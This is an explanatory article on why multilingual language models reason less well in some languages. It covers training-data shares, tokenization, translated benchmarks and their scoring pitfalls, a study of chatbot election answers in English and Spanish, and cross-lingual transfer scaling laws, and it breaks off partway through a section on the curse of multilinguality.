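# Language bias in multilingual language models: how the language of training data affects reasoning in other languages

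## How a language model learns its languages

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, usually in many languages, so it can also answer in many languages, though not equally well. In reasoning, language bias means that a model's ability depends on the language of the question. For example, a model may solve a problem in English but fail the same problem in Swahili or Telugu. Researchers call the difference in accuracy between a model's best language and another language, on the same problems, the multilingual reasoning gap. The usual explanation is that most of the training text, and nearly all of the worked reasoning in it, is in English. This is correct, but it does not explain at what stage between training and answering the ability is lost.

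A simple arithmetic problem in English might be "Asha has 12 oranges. She gives 5 to her brother and then buys 8 more. How many does she have now?" The same problem in Swahili is *Asha ana machungwa 12. Anampa kaka yake machungwa 5, kisha ananunua mengine 8. Sasa ana machungwa mangapi?* The answer is 15. A Swahili verb can include the subject, tense and object, so *anampa* alone means "she gives him". A model that hasn't learned these parts well may misread the sentence as saying that the brother gives Asha oranges. It would then add 5 instead of subtracting it and answer 25. Another model may understand the problem but make a mistake while working through the steps in Swahili.

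MGSM is a set of 250 school math problems that are the same in each language. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested two small models of similar size from 2024 on these problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved 95.2% in English and 15.2% in Swahili, while Gemma-2-9B solved 89.6% and 75.6%. Both models were given the same Swahili problems, so the difficulty of the language itself cannot explain the gap between their Swahili scores.

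Some researchers use "language bias" to mean a change in which source, opinion or tone a model favours when the language changes. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) planted two contradictory sentences, each in a different language, in collections of news articles. For example, one sentence might name Delcroft as the singer of an invented band and the other Ashwren. They then swapped the two languages and asked again, and if the answer changed with the language, they counted that as a sign of preference. Across twelve models and five languages, nearly every reply gave one name without mentioning the conflict. The prompt asked for only a name, but most conflicts still went unmentioned in trials without this instruction. Models tended to pass over the Russian sentence and favour the one in the language of the question. Anthropic's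 *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) classifies the values that its Claude models expressed in 309,815 conversations in twenty languages. With task, topic and the user's own values held constant, replies leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most toward rigour in English and Russian. Two people asking about the same business plan in Hindi and in Russian might therefore come away with different impressions of it. Anthropic suspects uneven training data but does not know the cause. In both studies, the model chooses among answers that the question doesn't rule out. The question about Asha's oranges has one correct answer, so a model that gets it wrong in Swahili lacks an ability that it shows in English.

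### From raw text to a reasoning model

Before a language model processes text, a component called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models, released in 2024, have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, including 28,000 intended for languages other than English. A token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, according to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Words without a token of their own are split into several tokens, so the same sentence often takes more tokens in a language that the vocabulary covers poorly.

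Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of learning. The model sees a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training then compares this forecast with the token that really follows. For a text of *T* tokens the penalty, or loss, is

loss = −(1/*T*) · Σ log *p*(token *t* | all tokens before *t*)

A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one that it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. An algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

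Every token counts once in the formula, so a language that supplies one token in ten thousand supplies roughly one ten-thousandth of the correction. The formula also has a single set of parameters for all languages, so what the model learns about giving and subtracting from English text can help it answer a Swahili question, provided that it connects the two. The effect of training in one language on performance in another is called cross-lingual transfer. Transfer can improve performance, but it can also reduce it when languages compete for the same parameters.

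Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training, the later stages that shape behaviour, teaches it to answer them. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model questions with good answers, and it learns to predict those answers much as it learned to predict web pages. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. School mathematics suits this method because a program can check the final number. A program that checks only whether the final answer is 15 gives the same reward whether the model wrote the preceding steps in Swahili or in English.

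Reasoning models, the type now dominant for hard problems, write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace might be two lines for Asha's oranges, but it can run to tens of thousands of tokens for a competition problem. The model uses the steps it has already written to predict the next one, so it can break a long calculation into short ones.

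A model's reasoning trace can be in a different language from the question and answer. A person may ask in Swahili and receive an answer in Swahili while the model reasons in English, which is called English-pivot reasoning. Reasoning in the user's language throughout is called in-language reasoning. Fine-tuning on example traces teaches a model both how to reason and which language to reason in.

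### The languages in the training text

Estimates of how much of the web is in English depend on what is counted. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026, and the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, from the same month, puts it at nearly half of all web addresses. *www state of multilingualism*, by OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, accounts for the several language versions that many sites offer. It estimates that about 20% of web pages are in English and 19% are in Chinese.

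Many training corpora draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) processed almost a hundred snapshots of it for *FineWeb2*, and a language classifier marked about 40% of the documents as English.

Developers have often used much more English than that. According to figures collected in *MEXA* (2024), English made up over 92% of the training text for GPT-3 and 89.7% for Llama 2, both older models. Ukrainian made up 0.07% of Llama 2's data. Penedo and colleagues' corpus alone holds some 25 billion words of Ukrainian after cleaning, so scarcity cannot fully explain such a small share.

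Llama 3's training mix was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Code is a category of its own, so the 92% outside the multilingual category was not all English, but mathematics and reasoning alone received about three times the multilingual share. Meta chose the 8% by experiment, balancing scores on English tests against scores on multilingual ones. A developer with other priorities would have chosen a different share.

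Song and colleagues report that 86.2% of FineWeb is English, but FineWeb is an English-only dataset and its companion, FineWeb2, excludes English, so the figure cannot describe either dataset alone. It is closer to the English share of Llama 2's training data than to that of Common Crawl, and it is safer not to use it as the share of English in web text.

The remaining data is spread very unevenly across the other languages. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model trained partly on FineWeb2, lists each large language's share of that corpus. Russian, Chinese, German, Spanish and Japanese make up 52% of the documents, and the ten largest languages make up about three quarters. Penedo and colleagues count 589 billion words in Russian, 221 billion in French, 0.9 billion in Telugu and 0.57 billion in Swahili. Swahili, with about a thousandth as many words as Russian, is still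 among the eighty largest of the corpus's 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 203 of these combinations have at least 10,000 documents.

The content of a small corpus matters as much as its size. In 70% of the 1,868 combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. Such text can teach vocabulary and grammar, but it is unlikely to show someone working through a sum and correcting a mistake. Mislabelling adds to the problem, because if a classifier assigns even a tiny fraction of a big language's pages to a small related language, those pages can outnumber the genuine ones. Before extra filtering, wrongly labelled pages sometimes made up more than 90% of a small language's supposed data.

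Reasoning data is even more heavily English. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the open datasets that developers use to teach models to write reasoning traces. OpenThoughts3, one of the most widely used, is entirely English, as was the first release of Nemotron, NVIDIA's post-training data. Nemotron's second release translates questions and answers into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Japanese but leaves the traces in English, so a Spanish example has a question in Spanish, several pages of reasoning in English, and an answer in Spanish. The few exceptions are mostly mathematics, and include a set of traces in five languages for a model called M-Thinker and a collection in roughly thirty languages from the company Lightblue.

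Unpublished training data may differ from published data, but there is little evidence. Qwen3's developers do not publish its post-training data. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is optimised for Chinese and English and may fall back on English when the question is in another language. The contrast between the stages of training is sharpest in Qwen3.5-4B, which supports 201 languages but, according to Mofakhami and colleagues, learned to reason from English traces only.

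This imbalance has a different cause from the one in pretraining. Pretraining data includes web pages that people wrote in their own languages for their own purposes. Long reasoning traces hardly exist on the web, so developers train new models on traces generated by earlier strong models, which mostly reason in English.

Translating English reasoning traces can help make up for the shortage in other languages, but it is hard to do well. A trace can be tens of thousands of tokens long, translation systems have rarely been trained on such material, and one mistranslated condition can make every later step wrong. Mofakhami and colleagues set out to build a model that reasons in the user's language, but they still assembled about 2.2 million English reasoning examples and capped translated ones at 5,000 each for most of their 44 other languages. They also removed prompts with requirements that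 translation tends to break, such as an exact word count. Instruction data without traces was much easier to find, and they gathered about 4.9 million examples in 67 languages.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

Researchers call a language high-resource if much digital text is available for training and low-resource if little is. The best-known attempt to make this distinction precise is *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). NLP, or natural language processing, is the field that builds language technology. The paper groups languages into six classes using two measures. The first is the amount of unlabelled text, estimated by the number of Wikipedia pages. The second is the number of labelled datasets, in which people have marked the right answers, listed in two large catalogues.

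| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, German, Japanese, French |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Hindi, Korean, Vietnamese |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Bengali |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Swahili, Zulu, Irish |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Telugu, Navajo, Bhojpuri |
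| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |

In a three-way division, classes 4 and 5 are high-resource, class 3 is mid-resource and classes 0 to 2 are low-resource. The original work by Joshi and colleagues gives some support for the boundary between classes 2 and 3, because it groups classes 0 to 2 together as languages with limited data or none. The placements of Telugu and Hindi come from *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), which applies the same scheme.

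The taxonomy dates from 2020 and measures things that mattered more then. Pretraining now draws on web pages far beyond Wikipedia, and ranking languages by the amount of web text changes their order. Telugu is a class below Swahili in the table but has more than one and a half times as many words in FineWeb2. Mofakhami and colleagues sort languages into four tiers by their number of pages in Common Crawl. Telugu ranks above Swahili there too, and Hindi drops to the third tier alongside Telugu.

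Other authors set the boundary between high- and low-resource languages to fit their experiments. Song and colleagues count Korean and Vietnamese as low-resource, along with Thai and Swahili. *Apertus* includes Vietnamese among its twenty high-resource languages. It also includes Danish but omits Korean, which has more documents in FineWeb2. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term and found little agreement on what it means. The label has not become rarer since, and *ABAQUS* (2026) counts 4,789 papers in the field's main archive that apply it or a similar one to a language. A result for "low-resource languages" may therefore come from Korean, which has 49 billion words in FineWeb2, or from Swahili, which has about one eighty-fifth as many.

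## How large the gap is and how it is measured

A figure for the gap means little without knowing which languages and which test it refers to. Researchers usually measure the gap with a parallel test, which asks a model the same questions in several languages, so a lower score in Telugu than in English cannot come from harder questions. But nearly all of these tests were first written in English, so a bad translation can lower the Telugu score.

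### The parallel tests

The Swahili scores in the previous section come from MGSM, a 2022 test. Professional translators translated its problems by hand from English into ten languages, including Telugu, Bengali, Thai and Swahili. Every answer is a number, so lucky guesses are rare. PolyMath, a 2025 test, covers eighteen languages and includes much harder problems, up to olympiad level. A language model produced the first translations, and language experts corrected them.

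Most of the other parallel tests come from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English exam of about 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Global-MMLU extends this exam to 42 languages and separates the questions that depend on knowledge of a particular culture from those that don't. Its translations come from professionals, volunteers and Google Translate. Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *MMLU-ProX* that this mixture makes the quality vary in ways that are hard to quantify, so a low score could reflect either a weak model or a weak translation.

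The MMLU-ProX test is based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with ten options per question and more reasoning. It has the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. Four specialists first cleaned up the English text, because any error there would carry over into every translation. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model, then translated the questions, checked its translations against the English and revised them. A second model compared the result with the original and flagged serious discrepancies for people to resolve. This was OpenAI's o3 for Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof, and GPT-4.1 for the other languages.

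Finally, two professional translators per language rated a sample of the translations in fifteen languages. On a scale of 1 to 5, accuracy averaged 4.70 in Chinese, 4.14 in Wolof and 4.06 in Yoruba. The Yoruba law questions first scored so low that the team translated them all again. This is careful work by the standards of the field, but the sample was only 280 questions, about one in forty, and thirteen of the translated languages were not rated this way. The ratings were also lowest in the languages where models score worst, so translation quality may explain a small part of the gap there.

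### Scores on MMLU-ProX

Xuan and colleagues tested 36 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them. Microsoft's Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, and the other three are much larger.

| Language | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.5 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 71.5 |
| French | 81.3 | 75.7 | 80.6 | 61.9 |
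| Hindi | 77.5 | 74.5 | 78.7 | 47.8 |
| Telugu | 71.9 | 65.9 | 77.9 | 24.1 |
| Swahili | 75.0 | 71.9 | 70.8 | 35.2 |
| Zulu | 67.3 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 11.5 |
| Yoruba | 57.0 | 53.4 | 49.3 | 23.1 |
| Wolof | 58.6 | 43.2 | 36.9 | 8.1 |

The paper's headline figure is a gap of up to 24.3 points, between the best score any model reached in French (81.3%) and the best in Yoruba (57.0%). People normally use one model, though, and the gap within a single model can be larger. Qwen3-235B scored 44 points lower in Wolof than in English, and Phi-4 scored 47 points lower in Telugu than in English. The order of the languages also depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1 did better in Swahili than in Telugu, while Qwen3-235B did better in Telugu.

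Reasoning traces helped most in the languages where the model was weakest. DeepSeek-R1 writes long traces, and DeepSeek-V3, an otherwise similar model, does not. The two were level in English, but R1 was ahead by 9.3 points in Yoruba and 11.3 in Wolof. Reasoning did not always help in weaker languages, though. When Xuan and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-32B, its Zulu score rose from 17.9% to 35.2%, but its Yoruba score fell from 25.7% to 18.8%.

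Larger models also score higher. Among Qwen3 models without the reasoning mode, going from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the score from 59.2% to 71.8% in English, from 47.1% to 62.4% in Hindi and from 5.6% to 26.1% in Wolof. Random guessing on ten-option questions would get about 10% right, so only the largest of these models was clearly better than guessing in Wolof.

Scores well below 10% need a different explanation. InternLM3-8B, a small Chinese model, scored 22.2% in Hungarian but 0.6% in both Wolof and Yoruba and 0.0% in Czech. Random guessing would score higher than 0.6%, so the model probably failed to give its answers in a form that the scoring program could read. GPT-4o scored 59.9% in English but 70.6% in Serbian. A fault in collecting or scoring the English answers seems more likely than much better reasoning in Serbian. Individual scores in such tables are therefore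 weak evidence, but every model in the table above scored lower in Wolof than in French.

### Where frontier models stand

On the older and easier MMLU questions, the best current models have almost closed the gap. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists each current Claude model's Global-MMLU scores as percentages of its English score. An older version of the page gives the same kind of figures for models from 2025, two of which appear in the last columns here.

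| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 4.1 (2025) | Haiku 4.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Hindi | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 92.4 |
| Bengali | 99.2 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 90.4 |
| Swahili | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 94.0 | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| Yoruba | 98.5 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 87.0 | 80.3 | 52.7 |

In 2025 Anthropic's small model, Haiku 4.5, reached 52.7% of its English score in Yoruba. Its successor reaches 87.0%, and Fable 5.2, the strongest of the current models, reaches 98.5%. Anthropic tested the older models on a professional translation of MMLU into fourteen languages and the current ones on a different test, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the small model's gain is too large to be explained by a change of translators.

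The gap is still larger for small models than for large ones. Haiku 5.5 loses 13% of its English score in Yoruba, while Fable 5.2 loses 1.5%. This matters because small models are cheaper, and people who speak low-resource languages often live in countries where price limits which models they can use. These figures also come from the highest effort setting, at which a model may reason at length before it answers, so the gap may be wider when the same model replies quickly.

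The closest independent figure for Google's models is an average across sixteen languages. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, which uses a shortened version of the test, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in May 2026 with 93.2%, before Google released Gemini 4. This average cannot establish that the gap is small, because a model that scored 95% in fifteen languages and 65% in Yoruba would average 93.1%.

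### What distorts the scores

Anthropic's ratios make the remaining differences look smaller than they are to a user, who notices wrong answers. Suppose that a model scores 90% in English and reaches 95% of that in another language. Its score there is 85.5%, so its errors rise from 10 in every 100 questions to 14.5, an increase of 45%. In general, if *A* is the English accuracy and *r* the ratio, the number of errors grows by the factor

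(1 − *r* · *A*) / (1 − *A*)

If Haiku 5.5 scored 90% in English, its ratio of 87.0% in Yoruba would mean more than twice as many errors in Yoruba as in English. For a given ratio, the relative increase in errors is larger when the English score is higher. A ratio of 98.5% means about 14% more errors for a model that scores 90% in English, but 29% more for a model that scores 95%.

The ratio is also misleading at the low end because guessing earns points. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. Suppose a model either knows the answer or picks at random. If it scores 80% in English, it knows about 73% of the answers. If its Yoruba score is 52.7% of its English score, as Haiku 4.5's was, it scores 42% in Yoruba and knows only about 23% of the answers. It therefore knows less than a third as many answers in Yoruba as in English, although its score is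 more than half as high.

Translation errors have the opposite effect, and they may account for most of the remaining gap in the strongest models. Suppose that 2% of the Yoruba questions are so badly translated that a model can only guess at them. A model that scores 90% in English and is equally good in Yoruba would lose 1.3 points, which gives a ratio of 98.6%. Fable 5.2's ratio is 98.5%. Nobody knows the true share of badly translated questions, but even a small share could produce a gap of this size. Anthropic also leaves out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer. These make up at most 1.7% of the questions for any score, which is about the size of Fable 5.2's whole gap in Yoruba.

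Easy tests can also hide differences. Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.2% in English on MGSM, solving 238 of 250 problems. Stronger models can solve at most twelve more, so two models that differ greatly on hard mathematics may score about the same. Chance can also move a score of 95% on 250 problems by nearly three points in either direction. If a model scores 97% in English and 95% in Bengali on MGSM, the difference may be real, but the test is too small to show it. Likewise, near-equal scores on Global-MMLU do not establish that Fable 5.2 reasons equally well in Swahili and English on harder problems.

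The content of the questions can also affect the measured gap. Translations of MMLU keep its subjects on US history and US foreign policy. A question in Yoruba about the powers of the US Senate mostly tests whether the model can apply something it read in English, since few people have written about the Senate in Yoruba. Such questions may make the gap look larger than it would be on questions that Yoruba speakers actually ask. The exam also contains hardly anything about Nigerian law or history, which a model trained on English text may know very little about in any language, and this omission may make the gap look smaller.

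Another problem with multiple-choice tests is that a model may favour an option because of its position in the list. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models the same MMLU questions four times, with the correct answer always at A in the first run, always at B in the second, and so on. A model unaffected by position would get the same score in all four runs, so the difference between its best and worst scores measures the bias. They repeated the test with professional translations into Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

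GPT-5.2's scores differed by 3.6 points in English and by 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-30B's differed by 3.4 points in English, 18.5 in Arabic and 27.5 in Japanese. Not every model followed this pattern. The larger Qwen3-235B was slightly steadier in Arabic than in English, and DeepSeek-V4's scores differed by at most 3.4 points in every language. The comparison also slightly favours English, because Li and colleagues used the full test of about 14,000 questions in English but a sample of 1,425 in each other language. With a sample that small, chance alone can produce a difference of about two points between runs. That could explain DeepSeek-V4's results, but it is far too small to explain GPT-5.2's in Chinese.

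Correct answers are usually spread about equally across A, B, C and D, so a model that tends to choose A will guess right on some questions and wrong on others. This tendency lowers its score only when it overrides an answer the model would otherwise have got right. That happens most easily when the model is unsure, as it more often is outside English. Long reasoning nearly removes the problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode scored almost the same wherever the correct answer was placed, so position bias probably has little effect on Anthropic's figures, since those models reasoned at length. The bias could matter a good deal for a small model that answers immediately.

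### Reading compared with people

An exam such as MMLU tests knowledge and language together. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) tried to test understanding alone, and they compared the models with people. They used 40 short scenarios with common words, each followed by a yes-or-no question. One scenario reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The hard part is keeping track of who did what to whom, as in the Swahili problem, where a model must work out who gives oranges to whom.

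Linguists, each working in their native language, adapted the English scenarios into eleven other languages. Forty native speakers of each of the twelve languages, 480 people in all, answered every question three times. The models were GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3, all now old, and each went through the questions in 40 separate runs. Both people and models had to answer in one word. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers in eight of the twelve languages.

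| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Turkish | 96 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| Chinese | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

People scored between 94% and 98% in every language. Only GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian matched human scores. In Japanese, a high-resource language, DeepSeek-V3 scored at about chance level.

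English was not the best language for any of the three models. It came sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. For Grok-3 it was among the top five, and the differences among those five were too small to be significant. On MMLU-ProX, DeepSeek-R1 also scored higher in French and Indonesian than in English, though by less than two points. The amount of training data does not easily explain GPT-4o's 92% in Catalan, which has far less text on the web than English. Text in Spanish, a close relative, may have helped.

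Moskvina and colleagues found that models did better in languages whose vocabulary is close to that of Spanish. But they chose Spanish as the reference after seeing that it had the best scores, so the result partly follows from the method. Spanish, Italian and Catalan are closely related, and most of the models did well in all three.

The study also has only 40 scenarios, so each one is worth 2.5 points, and one awkward adaptation would lower that language's score in every run. All the scenarios follow the same sentence pattern, and some languages needed different verbs to express it. The models could not reason before answering, and the scoring counted replies such as "unclear" as wrong. The test therefore shows how well these models understood text in 2025 without reasoning first, and current models that do reason first would probably do better. The results still undermine the assumption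 that models always understand English best. The English advantage in other tests may come more from the knowledge and worked reasoning in English training data than from better comprehension of English.

### What the gap means for users

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested chatbots on practical questions about voting rather than multiple-choice questions, which people rarely ask them. The researchers conducted the study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. They wrote fifteen questions for each of ten US states, on topics such as registration, identity documents and postal votes, and prepared complete answers from official sources. In June 2026, they put the questions to six chatbots in English and in Spanish. All six could search the web. Analysts judged whether each reply was accurate and complete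 enough for someone to act on.

Across the six models, 71% of the English replies were accurate and complete, against 55% of the Spanish ones. The source report gives this gap as 16 points, although one passage gives it as 14. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the smallest drop, from 89% in English to 82% in Spanish. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 dropped by 14 points, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark each dropped by more than 20. Each model answered 150 questions once in each language, so GPT-5.5's drop is close to what chance can produce, but the overall gap is far larger than chance can explain.

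Omissions caused about two thirds of the gap. A Spanish reply usually gave the main fact correctly but left out a deadline, an exception or one of the accepted documents, which can still keep someone from voting. When asked in Spanish whether one can vote by mail in a given state, the models gave a complete answer 42% of the time, 35 percentage points less than in English. Outright errors and outdated rules appeared in 18% of Spanish replies, compared with 12% of English ones. Some Spanish replies translated terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices.

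These results show a larger gap than the exam scores do. On the MMLU questions, every Claude model in the table above reaches at least 96% of its English score in Spanish, and the current ones reach at least 98%. On the election questions, Sonnet 4.6 reached only about 78% of its English score. The format probably explains part of the difference, because a multiple-choice exam supplies the right answer and a model cannot leave half of it out. A model can therefore score nearly as well on an exam in Spanish as in English and still give much worse help in practice, even though Spanish has plenty of text to train on. The gap is probably larger for speakers of Swahili or Yoruba, who also often pay more per question because their text takes more tokens.

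It is less clear why the Spanish answers were worse. According to ISD, De la Fuente suggested to the news site Factchequeado that the models had fewer sources to draw on in Spanish. However, the models cited much the same mix of sources in both languages. Overall, about a third of replies without citations were complete, but in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were complete, so a failure to search may do more harm in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues argue that better models alone are unlikely to close the gap, because the models omitted things they seemed to know. The results are mixed on this point, since the model that did best in English had the smallest drop and the second best had one of the largest.

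The gap nearly disappeared when a question contained a false claim about elections, such as one about fraud with postal votes. The models rejected the claim in 91% of the English replies and 89% of the Spanish ones. Journalists had checked these well-known controversies many times, so the results might differ for less familiar rumours. But a year earlier, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited the ten leading chatbots in seven languages and found more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*). In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the replies either contained a false claim or gave no answer. NewsGuard counted both as failures, although a chatbot that declines to answer doesn't mislead the user.

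## How pretraining data and the tokenizer shape each language

Pretraining experiments can measure how much training on English text helps a model predict the next token in a language such as Swahili, though this is a narrow measure of what carries over. The tokenizer also matters because it determines how much Swahili text fits into a given number of tokens.

### What text in other languages is worth

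In *ATLAS* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), the largest public study of this question, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues carried out 774 training runs on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained on web text in more than 400 languages and measured the loss on unseen text in 48 of them. They used a loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer's vocabulary, because otherwise a language with very short tokens would look easier to predict than it is.

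Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Developers use such formulas to plan large training runs from the results of small ones. The standard version is

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because no model can predict every next word. The term with *N* is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is the extra loss from limited text. Researchers fit *A*, *B*, α and β to their results.

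The amount of training text affects a model's loss in a language. The corpus that Longpre and colleagues used has 2.8 trillion tokens of English and 770 million of Swahili. For a model with 2 billion parameters that trains on all the English, their formula, with the values they found for English, gives a penalty for too little text of about 0.03 and a total loss of about 0.8. If English had only as much text as Swahili, the penalty would be about 0.9 and the total loss about 1.6.

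A real multilingual model also reads text in other languages, and for Swahili this text is worth something, though less than Swahili text. Longpre and colleagues therefore replaced *D* with the "effective data" for one target language:

effective data = *S*(target) + Σ τ(*i*) · *S*(helper *i*) + τ(rest) · *S*(rest)

Text in the target language counts in full, and each helper language has a weight τ, the value of one of its tokens to the target language. Longpre and colleagues gave separate weights to the three languages that most often appeared alongside the target in the training mixtures, and one shared weight to all the others. To illustrate with invented weights, suppose a model reads 0.7 billion tokens of Swahili, 100 billion of English with a weight of 0.05, and 200 billion in other languages with a weight of 0.01. The effective data for Swahili is 0.7 + 5 + 2 = 7.7 billion tokens,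 eleven times the actual amount of Swahili text.

The function *S* corrects for repetition. A developer who runs out of Swahili can show the model the same pages again, but each repetition teaches it less. If *U* is the number of different tokens available, then

*S*(*D*) = *D*, when *D* ≤ *U*

*S*(*D*) = *U* · [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(*D*/*U* − 1))) / λ], when *D* > *U*

The parameter λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With λ = 0.5, reading one billion tokens five times counts as 2.7 billion tokens, and no amount of repetition can count as more than 3 billion.

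Longpre and colleagues tested the formula on training runs they had not used to fit it. It explained 70% of the variation in loss when they counted only text in the target language, and 98% when they also counted the other languages. The separate weights for helper languages mattered mainly for new mixtures of languages, where they raised the figure from 66% to 82%. So the loss in one language depends on which other languages the model is trained on.

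### Which languages help each other

To compare pairs of languages, Longpre and colleagues defined a Bilingual Transfer Score. They first train a model on the target language alone for *d* tokens and note its loss. They then train a second model of the same size on a mixture that is half target language and half source language, and count the tokens, *b*, that it needs to reach the same loss:

transfer score = (2 · *d* − *b*) / *d*

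With *d* set at 42 billion tokens and models of 2 billion parameters, a bilingual model that needs 84 billion tokens scores 0, because it has trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language and the source language has made no difference. A model that needs only 70 billion scores (84 − 70) / 42 = +0.33, because it has trained on 35 billion tokens of the target language, 7 billion fewer. A model that needs 100 billion scores (84 − 100) / 42 = −0.38, because it needed 50 billion tokens of the target language to get as far as the first model got with 42 billion. Bilingual training can still be worthwhile when the score is negative, since the model also learns another language.

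English was among the five best source languages for 19 of 30 target languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. In a shorter account of *ATLAS* for developers, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) suggest that these three help so many others because web text in them is plentiful, varied and of good quality. Related languages also help each other. Norwegian benefits most from Swedish and German, and Malay benefits from Indonesian.

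Pairs that share a script scored −0.23 on average, and pairs that don't scored −0.39. Both averages are negative, so a typical partner language slows the learning of the target somewhat. By the formula, the average bilingual model would need about 94 billion tokens with a shared script and about 100 billion without one, compared with 84 billion if the partner had no effect. Sharing a language family also helped, though less. Sharing a script probably helps because it lets languages share tokens. Spanish and Portuguese both write *casa* for "house", so what the model learns about that token in one language is available in the other. Everyday spoken Urdu and Hindi are very similar, but they share almost no tokens because Urdu uses an Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari.

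Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. This finding is weaker than it looks, because Longpre and colleagues measured the score directly for only ten languages, of which Hindi had the least text. (The paper gives the number of measured pairs as 80 in one place and 90 in another.) They estimated the rest of the 1,444 scores from an experiment that took less compute, in which they continued training a multilingual model on one language and measured how its loss changed in the others. These estimates explained 85% of the variation in the measured pairs, but that check included no language with as little text as Pashto. The estimates also place Hebrew among the five best partners for 11 of the 30 targets, an odd result that the paper doesn't explain.

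Transfer often works better in one direction than in the other. Transfer between French and Spanish is about equal in both directions, as it is between Russian and Ukrainian, but the scores for Chinese and Farsi differ greatly depending on which is the source. Across all pairs, scores in the two directions were almost uncorrelated, so a developer can't assume that English gains from Swahili because Swahili gains from English.

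Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on one language with models trained on a mixture of about 400. The multilingual models needed more computation to reach the same loss in every language, with the largest increase for English. English data helps other languages more than their data helps English. A developer who judges a model mainly by its English therefore has a reason to keep the multilingual share of the training data small, as Meta did when it chose 8% for Llama 3.

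### The curse of multilinguality

When a developer adds languages without making a model larger, more of them compete for the same parameters and quality in each tends to fall. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured it by training models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with the same number of tokens for each language, and fitted this formula:

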